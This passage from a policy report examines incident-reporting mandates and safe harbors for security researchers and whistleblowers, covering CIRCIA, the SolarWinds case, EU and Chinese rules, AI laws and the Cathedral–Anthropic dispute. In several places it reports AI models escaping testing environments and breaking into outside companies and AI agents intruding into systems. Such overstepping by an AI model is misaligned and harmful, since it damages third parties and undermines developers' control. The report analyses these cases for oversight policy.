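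At the June meetings, several participants said the proposed definition of an incident would swamp CISA with reports of little value. Others complained about overlap with existing requirements. A company may skip the CIRCIA report if it has already sent another agency similar information on a similar timescale, but the proposed rule did not name any requirements that would qualify. A council led by the Department of Homeland Security had counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force in 2023. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into making the final rule fit the other requirements.

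CISA will also need people to read the reports. In September, while finishing the rule, it still had hundreds of critical jobs to fill, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

### SolarWinds and the risk of writing things down

CIRCIA reports are confidential, but publicly traded companies must also disclose information to their investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces that duty, and many security chiefs took one of its cases as a warning about candour.

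Russian hackers inserted malicious code into updates of Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds, and used it to spy on companies and several federal agencies. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. On 30 October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of defrauding investors. It alleged that internal messages and presentations described poor security practices, contrary to a security statement on the company's website. Paul, Weiss (2024), a law firm that filed a brief for more than 20 former officials, says the SEC had never before named a security chief as a defendant in such a case.

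Thirty security chiefs and organisations also objected. Their brief, *Motion of Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations* (Howard, Barton and Benjamin, 2024), argued that the SEC was turning Brown's warnings to his own superiors into evidence against him. A security chief who might face the same treatment would have a reason to stop recording weaknesses or looking for them. The SEC had also alleged that SolarWinds falsely said it was "still investigating" a point on which Brown had already formed a belief. The brief replied that the SEC was treating one responder's preliminary belief as an established fact, when it might still need checking. The former officials feared that companies would hesitate to give the government early, uncertain information if a court might later decide they should have published it.

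In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack, but let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the whole case for good. The SEC said in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that the decision does not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

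As a result, no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, and companies had to draw their own lessons. McDermott's *SEC dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* advises security chiefs to have every public statement vetted, because even statements outside formal securities filings can lead to claims from the SEC or shareholders. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that 78% of security chiefs surveyed by the software company Splunk said they worried about personal liability, up from 56% a year earlier. But nobody seems to have measured whether security chiefs now write less down or call the government later.

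The claim that survived in court was about a gap between what the company told the public and what its staff told one another. A company can close that gap by correcting the public statement or by keeping problems out of writing, and the second is easier. AI developers have the same incentive to keep problems out of writing, because they publish safety frameworks and test results, and California now forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. CIRCIA's protections would not cover an engineer's message that a safeguard doesn't work, because the engineer didn't write it to prepare a report.

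### Reporting a flaw before anyone has fixed it

Some governments also want reports of the flaws that make attacks possible. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and network equipment to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Anyone who finds a flaw may tell the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not give unpublished details to other foreign organisations or individuals.

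Less than three months later, on 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains it. Log4j is a free program that a vast number of other programs use to keep logs, and the flaw let a stranger take over a computer by getting it to log a short line of text. The ministry learned of the flaw from other sources on 9 December, while attack code was spreading publicly. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months for failing to report promptly.

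Alibaba Cloud had done what someone who finds a flaw is supposed to do under coordinated disclosure. It did not make Log4j, and the rule only encourages people to report flaws in other makers' products, though Alibaba's own services used Log4j. Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry about a flaw at least as early as they tell the maker.

The ministry could not have repaired Log4j itself, but with two weeks' notice it could have warned Chinese operators or let state hackers use the flaw. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The evidence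 is circumstantial, but if Microsoft is right, compulsory reports gave the Chinese government information it could act on, and it used some of that information for hacking.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower trigger. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw only if someone is already exploiting it. They must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Before then, companies had disclosed flaws mainly voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Manufacturers now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, and within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

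Each report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through the online platform described in ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In October 2023, well before the law passed, more than 50 security specialists, including people from Google, ESET and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected in a letter to EU officials. They warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also feared that companies would be less willing to work with outside researchers if every flaw the researchers reported might have to be disclosed to the government. Some participants in CISA's 2026 meetings raised a similar concern about CIRCIA,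 whose reports could gather details of companies' defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place.

EU legislators kept the reporting duty but changed how reports are shared. The national team that receives a report may, for security reasons, delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, and the European Commission has adopted a separate act on when it may do so. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only an outline. Defenders of the law also point out that attackers already know about every flaw that gets reported.

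That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because often only one attacker knows about a flaw. A flaw that one intelligence service is quietly using against a few embassies would become far more dangerous if a criminal gang stole the list. The narrow trigger keeps the list short, but somebody has shown that every flaw on it can be exploited. The option to delay is a better answer, if the national teams use it. The researchers also asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence, but the legislators did not include one in the law.

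### The AI laws

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but fines only those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act requires reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The reporting deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

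| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Theft of weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same list | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights |
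| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
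| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law, but the state may pass reports to other agencies and the federal government | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three authorities appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California must publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, which should give outsiders their first figures. New York's duty has not begun.

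The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader reporting duty than the current law. It would have covered a theft of model weights that injured nobody, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's but removed the broader duty, which would have produced more reports.

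California requires little information in an incident report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. It does not require a later report on the cause. Developers that have signed the EU code must provide a root cause analysis, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

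The AI Act has a separate incident-reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

The escapes of summer 2026, in which models hacked real organisations, show how much the triggers for reporting matter. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, so California's law would have required a report only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The EU code covers cyberattacks by a model, so a developer that had signed it would have had five days to report. However, a lawyer might argue that the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model.

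### A theft of model weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, a developer in California finds that an intruder copied the weights of its best model over the weekend. The developer is publicly traded, sells access to the model in Europe and has signed the EU code. Nobody has been harmed so far.

| Regime | Who learns of the theft | Latest time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A national response team and ENISA | Tuesday 9 a.m. for a warning, Thursday 9 a.m. for details | Only if the break-in also threatens the security of a product, such as the developer's phone app |
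| CIRCIA | CISA | Thursday 9 a.m. | Only if the final rule is in force by then and covers the developer |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office | Saturday 6 February | None |
| SEC disclosure rule | Investors, and so everyone | Tuesday 9 February, if the developer decides on Wednesday 3 February that the theft is material | The Attorney General may allow a delay for national security or public safety |
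| California, SB 53 | Nobody | No deadline | The theft has not led to death or injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | No deadline | The theft has not led to death or injury |
| China's vulnerability rule | The industry ministry | Two days after the maker of the flawed product learns of the flaw | Only if the thief used a flaw in a product that the Chinese rule covers |

Under the two American laws written for frontier AI, the states would learn nothing. An office in Brussels would learn of the theft by Saturday, but it has no way to pursue the thief. The FBI and the NSA are best placed to do that, but neither is entitled to a report. They would depend on a phone call from the developer or on CISA, which under CIRCIA could pass the information to any federal agency for a cybersecurity purpose. The developer probably would call the FBI on Monday, because it would want its property back.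 Reporting duties matter more when a developer would rather keep the theft quiet until after a product launch.

Other developers might be the thief's next targets, but they have no right to be told about the theft either. CISA could warn them without naming the victim, though there are so few frontier developers that they might well guess which one it was.

In April, someone uses the stolen copy, with its safeguards removed, to attack a hospital, harming patients. The reporting deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York could now start to run, but only once the developer learns that the attack involved its model. It may never find out, because the copy runs on other people's computers and sends no logs back. Any report that does arrive will help investigators more than the hospital.

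The July version of the FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by requiring a report on unauthorised access to weights whether or not anyone is hurt. But CIRCIA does not let officials regulate a developer based on a report alone. If the intruder were still inside the developer's network on Thursday, and a federal official had the power to order its other models offline, that order might count as regulation. Officials would then have to find the same facts another way while the intruder kept copying files. An AI law would need an explicit exception for emergency containment.

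### Are the developers' warnings justified?

FMF advised governments in May not to let voluntary sharing trigger reporting duties by accident. In the weight theft, for example, a rival might see the stolen weights for sale and warn the developer. CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the warning may start it. The developer's lawyers might then prefer rivals to send vague warnings, or none. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by giving the recipient a short, fixed period to check a warning before the 72 hours begin. They should not exempt incidents that first came to light through sharing, since a developer could then avoid reporting any embarrassing incident by mentioning it to a competitor.

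The SolarWinds case gives some support to FMF's objection to short deadlines, because the SEC treated an early, cautious statement as a false one. Deadlines can also give criminals leverage. In November 2023, shortly before the SEC's four-day disclosure rule took effect, a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the gang's attack. Companies also used the filing meant for material attacks to announce ones that might not be material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to stop.

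But those problems arise mainly when the first report is public or when someone can use it against the company. Since 2022, American banks have had 36 hours to notify their regulators of a serious computer incident, and a phone call is enough. The five banks' supervisors would probably know by the second day, before any AI authority did. CISA told critics of its 72-hour limit that a company could report what little it knew and send the rest later. A 24-hour notice that covers only what happened, what is still running and whom to call should leave engineers free to investigate, as long as a fuller report follows. California's deadline is much longer and the state requires no follow-up, so officials find out late and may never learn the cause.

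The record so far supports the remaining warning, that a reporting mandate does not create an ability to respond. CISA has spent years on a rule that could bring in tens of thousands of reports a year, and was still short of staff this autumn. California sends its AI reports to an office that mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, although it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, say that CIRCIA provides for quick notification but not deep investigation, and they want a separate board with subpoena power to find out what role AI played in an attack. These gaps are a reason to fund analysts when the mandate is passed, but a poor reason to delay it, because analysts without reports would learn mainly what developers chose to tell them.

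Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. In 2025 Chinese hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 companies and government agencies. Egan and Nie note that Anthropic caught them only because it was monitoring its own platform. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen anything to report. Even on a developer's own systems, the first person to notice a problem may be a customer, an outside researcher or a junior engineer, and none of these laws requires that person to report it.

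## Do safe harbors for researchers and employees bring flaws to light?

An outside researcher who reports a flaw may face prosecution or a lawsuit over how they found it, and an employee who reports one may lose their job. Since 2016 American public bodies have removed some of these risks for people who study ordinary software, and have received tens of thousands of reports. People who study AI models have less protection. Employees of AI developers have some protection, provided they report their concerns to the right recipient.

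### How reporting a flaw became risky

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. Congress did not define authorization and made no exception for people trying to help. The computer's owner can also sue under the Act if the access cost at least $5,000 within a year, and a company can easily spend that much investigating an intrusion.

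For years, prosecutors and companies argued that people exceeded their access whenever they broke a website's terms of service. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his access, because his job gave him permission to use the database. The Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

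The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 added a further risk. It bans bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A researcher can therefore break the law by unlocking a car's software to look for flaws, even without pirating anything. In 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that his team's paper on weaknesses in music-protection technology could lead to legal action under the Act. The team withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another about four months later, after the association had said it would not sue.

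Some public bodies have also acted against people who found flaws in their systems. In August 2008 three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in Boston's subway fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The transit authority sued them under the anti-hacking law, and the day before the talk a federal judge ordered them not to share anything that would help people defeat the fare system's security. The students cancelled the talk, but people at the conference already had the slides, and the authority itself had put the students' confidential report in the public court file. Ten days later another judge let the order end, finding that the law probably didn't cover giving a talk.

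The authority had some reason to complain, because the students had advertised their talk with a promise of free subway rides and met its representatives less than a week beforehand. But people who wait for a fix can still get into trouble. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a public Missouri government web page. The newspaper told the state's education department and held the story until the page was offline. Governor Mike Parson then called Renaud a hacker, referred the matter to a county prosecutor, and said the episode could cost taxpayers $50 million. Internal emails later showed that education officials had first planned to thank the newspaper. The prosecutor took four months to decide against charges.

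Cases like these are rare, but researchers know about them. In a 2016 survey by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. Fear of legal action seems to have stopped some reports but not most, although researchers who never report flaws were probably less likely to answer the survey.

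### What public bodies changed

In April 2016 the Defense Department invited hackers to attack five of its public websites. The programme, called Hack the Pentagon, was the federal government's first bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. The department ran it through HackerOne, a company that specialises in bug bounties. More than 1,400 people registered and over 250 sent in a report. In under a month they found 138 flaws that the department accepted as valid and new. The programme cost about $150,000, half of it in rewards. Ash Carter, then Defense Secretary, said hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost more than $1 million.

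That November the department opened a permanent channel through which anyone in the world can report flaws. It pays nothing but had received 50,000 reports by March 2024, so researchers evidently don't report only for money.

In September 2020, CISA gave each civilian agency about six months to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and where to send what they find. By the end of 2022, researchers had reported about 1,300 valid flaws through a platform CISA set up for the agencies, and the agencies had fixed more than four fifths of them.

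Meanwhile the Library of Congress, which reviews exemptions from the digital lock rule every three years, was loosening copyright law. Its 2015 exemption for security research covered only certain kinds of product, such as consumer devices and cars. The Library dropped that limit in 2018, and in 2021 it removed a condition that denied the exemption to researchers who broke any other law. The Justice Department acted last, in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. It took most of its definition of good faith from the copyright exemption.

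| Measure | Whom it protects | From whom | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Registered US participants | The Defense Department | Test only the listed websites and follow the programme's rules |
| CISA's order, 2020 | Anyone, including foreigners and people who report anonymously | The agency that owns the system, which promises not to pursue or recommend legal action | Make a good-faith effort to follow the agency's policy |
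| Copyright exemption, as revised in 2021 | Anyone who gets around a digital lock for security research | Anyone who would sue or prosecute under the digital lock rule | Acquire the device lawfully or have the system owner's permission, avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security |
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Federal prosecutors, under the anti-hacking law | Test solely to find or fix a security flaw, plan the test to avoid harm, and do not extort anyone |

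The report counts are good evidence that people respond to a clear invitation, but weaker evidence about the effect of the legal promise, because agencies generally published the promise and the reporting address together. An address matters a lot by itself. In a 2018 HackerOne survey, nearly a quarter of hackers had failed to report a flaw because the company gave them no way to do so. Nobody seems to have measured whether reports rose after the Justice Department changed its policy.

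### Why researchers can still be sued

The 2022 policy is an instruction from the Justice Department to its own lawyers. It doesn't change what the anti-hacking law forbids, defendants can't enforce it in court, and the department can withdraw it. Companies can still sue researchers under the same law and for breach of contract, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state hacking laws. So the policy would not have helped in Boston, where a transit authority sued, or in Missouri, where a county prosecutor decided whether to bring charges.

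In August 2024, two years after the policy took effect, Columbus, Ohio, sued David Ross, a researcher who also goes by Connor Goodwolf. A ransomware gang had published data stolen from the city, and the mayor had said the thieves' copy was unusable. Ross had shown reporters that it contained residents' personal information. The city sought damages, and a judge temporarily barred Ross from spreading the data. The city attorney said the case was about stolen police records, not free speech. The records were a real concern, but residents had learned from Ross that they were at risk.

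Only legislators can give researchers firmer protection, as Belgium's did in 2023. A person who probes a Belgian organisation's systems without permission now commits no hacking offence if they mean no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell both the organisation and the national cyber centre what they found. They may not publish without the centre's agreement, so a public body decides, whereas in the United States a researcher who relies on a company's promise must usually accept the company's terms.

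### What AI researchers may test

Researchers can lose their accounts for testing an AI system, even if they only type requests to it and never probe a server. Around the end of 2023 Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned Reid Southen, a film artist who was testing whether the generator reproduced scenes from films. The Justice Department's policy covers only the search for security flaws, so it offers researchers limited reassurance. A researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages users' delusions has found an important problem, but a prosecutor might not consider it a security flaw.

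*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two voluntary commitments for developers. One is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established disclosure practice. The other is a technical safe harbor, a promise not to close the researcher's account. Developers could keep abusers from using this as an excuse by letting a university or another independent body vouch for researchers in advance, or by hearing appeals from people whose accounts they close. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

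The proposal's main condition is that a company should not decide "at the sole discretion" of its own staff whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power. Without an outside check, a company could withdraw protection from the researchers whose findings embarrass it.

A year later, Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes with safe harbors, covering many kinds of flaws, including harmful or biased output. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw, somewhat as CERT/CC does for software makers. This would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, which the researcher may not have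 permission to test.

Some researchers also asked the Library of Congress for a copyright exemption for people who get around a model's safeguards to study bias, harmful output and similar problems. In October 2024 the Library refused, on the advice of the Copyright Office, which accepted that the research was valuable but found that copyright law's ban on bypassing digital locks was not what prevented it. Researchers were complaining about closed accounts and restrictive terms, which an exemption would not have changed. The Office was probably right, so researchers need the developers' cooperation or a new law.

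Developers have offered researchers only partial safe harbors. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but only "in our sole determination", so the company has kept the power that the 2024 proposal objected to. The policy promises nothing about closed accounts. It also excludes jailbreaks and harmful output from the programme and asks people to report them to a separate email address. Researchers who do so can't be sure that the legal promise protects them.

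Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, also excludes jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of its safeguards against biological weapons, but it chose who could take part and required them to sign nondisclosure agreements. These restrictions are a reasonable precaution with such dangerous material, but they also let the company decide whether anyone else learns of a flaw.

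In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording for a safe harbor covering AI research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, promises not to sue, and waives terms of service that would forbid the testing. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. In the bank case, a researcher would therefore have needed promises from both the developer and the software vendor to test the accounting agent before it failed, and from a bank if the test touched its systems.

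### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 showed that a safe harbor may give little protection when a test runs through several companies' systems. Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup whose founders worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's former cost-cutting body. Its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems by exploiting flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used. The *Washington Post* obtained a draft of Cathedral's report. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral wrote that its agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

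Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as much smaller. It told the *Post* that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. The agents then reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. They did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

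The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of failing to disclose everything it did. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s reporting, includes Cathedral's reply that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good practice requires, and told the affected vendors about the flaws. Alex Stamos, who reviewed Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thinks connecting outside software to internal systems is risky for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

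If the May version of Anthropic's policy still applied in October, Cathedral had to meet several conditions. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. They may not read communications unless they come across them by accident, may not keep any data, and must report whatever data they saw. They also may not tell a third party about the flaw without Anthropic's written permission. Meeting transcripts and Slack messages would be hard to fit within those limits, though an agent might need to open one message to prove that it could. Whether Cathedral followed the rules depends on what its agents opened and kept. The companies dispute this, and the policy lets Anthropic alone decide whether Cathedral complied.

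Even if Anthropic decided in Cathedral's favour, it could only promise not to take action itself. The makers of the outside software could still sue or go to the police unless they had made similar promises. Cathedral has not named them publicly, so nobody else can check whether they have.

If Cathedral's account is accurate, the Justice Department's policy would probably have protected it from federal charges, because the policy applies regardless of who owns the system. Prosecutors would ask whether Cathedral tested solely to find flaws and planned the test to avoid harm. Earning money from security work does not rule out good faith, because otherwise no bounty hunter would qualify. The other protections would have helped little. The copyright exemption requires the owner's permission to test someone else's system, and it is no defence against a hacking claim. The federal agencies' disclosure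 policies cover the agencies' own systems, and HackerOne's wording for AI research covers AI systems, but Cathedral's agents got in through ordinary business software.

So Cathedral had fairly strong protection against federal prosecutors, but its other protection depended on the judgement of a company it had embarrassed. Anthropic doesn't appear to have sued, and the flaws came to light. Anthropic disabled the software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it. A less well-connected team might not have taken the risk. Cathedral has raised $160 million and works for at least three federal agencies, and one of its founders was the Pentagon's chief data officer.

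Those connections are also a reason to be cautious about Cathedral's account. The company sells protection against the kind of attack it carried out, and the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year. Neither company is a good judge of whether Cathedral acted in good faith. An independent body such as CERT/CC could examine the agents' logs for both sides, and a safe harbor could require the tester to keep those logs.

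### Would a safe harbor protect reckless testing?

A safe harbor might encourage people to run dangerous experiments on other people's systems. Even developers have struggled to test agents safely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into three outside companies earlier that year. No one had noticed until OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its records (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If a company with full control of its test environment can make that mistake, so can a student running a capable agent on a laptop.

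Existing safe harbors exclude much reckless behaviour, and none lets a researcher destroy data or demand money for silence. But a company can protect reckless or criminal behaviour even without a safe harbor. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded payment. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty program and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. Regulators were already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. The abuse was possible because the payment was secret. A rule requiring companies to report any real theft of data to a regulator, however they label the payment, would address this.

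Safe harbors have a more serious weakness when researchers test AI agents. The Justice Department asks whether a researcher carried out the test in a way "designed to avoid any harm", but an agent can act outside the limits of a test that a careful researcher designed to be harmless. A safe harbor for tests with agents should require researchers to confine the agent by technical means to systems they may test, have a person ready to stop it, keep complete logs, and report immediately if it gets out. It should also leave outsiders free to sue for damage, so that a developer whose model broke into another company's network would not be shielded from that company's claims merely because it was running a test.

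These conditions would cost money, and amateurs who can't meet them would have to test something else. Legislators could reasonably ask much less of people who only type questions into a chatbot, since they are unlikely to damage anyone's network. These lighter rules would still need an exception for the most dangerous results, because a working recipe for a pathogen can do harm as soon as a researcher publishes it.

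### When an employee finds the problem

Employees see evidence that no outside tester can reach, such as internal test results and logs from unreleased models. But they depend on the company for their pay and usually owe it confidentiality. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into how they had handled sensitive information.

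OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies and committed a "breach of trust". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had shared. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company can have good reasons to keep such information secret, because spies and thieves would want it.

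The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

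Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke a sensible rule or did their jobs in a way the company came to regret. The law probably doesn't protect them in either case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, explained that California protects people who take concerns to the government, the police or someone inside their company, but not those who take them to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

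### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, whose incident reporting rules took effect in January 2026, also contains the state's main protections for AI whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the permitted recipients as the state's attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers. Developers also may not use contracts, such as nondisclosure agreements, to prevent these reports.

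The law is narrower in which employees it covers. It protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The three researchers at OpenAI may well have qualified, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that model weights have been stolen may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A general California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

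Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on their response and brief their officers and directors quarterly, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their lawyers' fees. The internal channel may be the most useful part, because a junior employee can use it without first deciding to go outside the company. But it works only if the people who receive the complaint are willing to act on it, and an employee can use it only if they suspect something close to a catastrophe or a breach of the Act. California's threshold for a catastrophe is the same as the July FRONTIER Act's, so the failure at the five banks might not meet it.

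Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would extend protection to employees who report a security weakness or a danger to the public to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, though 22 groups had written in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The committee's statement also warned that severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI employees from coming forward. OpenAI had released former employees from such agreements in May 2024, after Vox reported that they could lose their shares for criticising the company.

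European Union law goes further in one respect. Its whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act on a report within a set period or if the public faces imminent danger. This lets employees go to the press when a regulator ignores them, but doesn't let them publish a company's secrets at the first disagreement.

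Neither Grassley's bill nor California's law would protect an employee who gave the same information to METR. Bullock's reluctance to extend protection that far is understandable, because an employee could then send model secrets to any organisation that called itself a safety group. But governments have been relying on METR and similar organisations for independent accounts of what happened inside a developer, and those organisations rely on the developer's staff. Staff who believe that a frank answer could get them fired will answer investigators cautiously.

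A narrower rule would fit this case better. Before an outside body investigates a serious incident, the law could require the developer to agree in writing on what its staff may share, and could protect anyone who stays within that agreement. The law could also require the developer to tell the regulator if it dismisses an employee who helped the investigation, and to explain why. The developer could still dismiss an employee who leaked secrets, but someone outside the company would see the evidence.

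## Can government run a response with borrowed experts?

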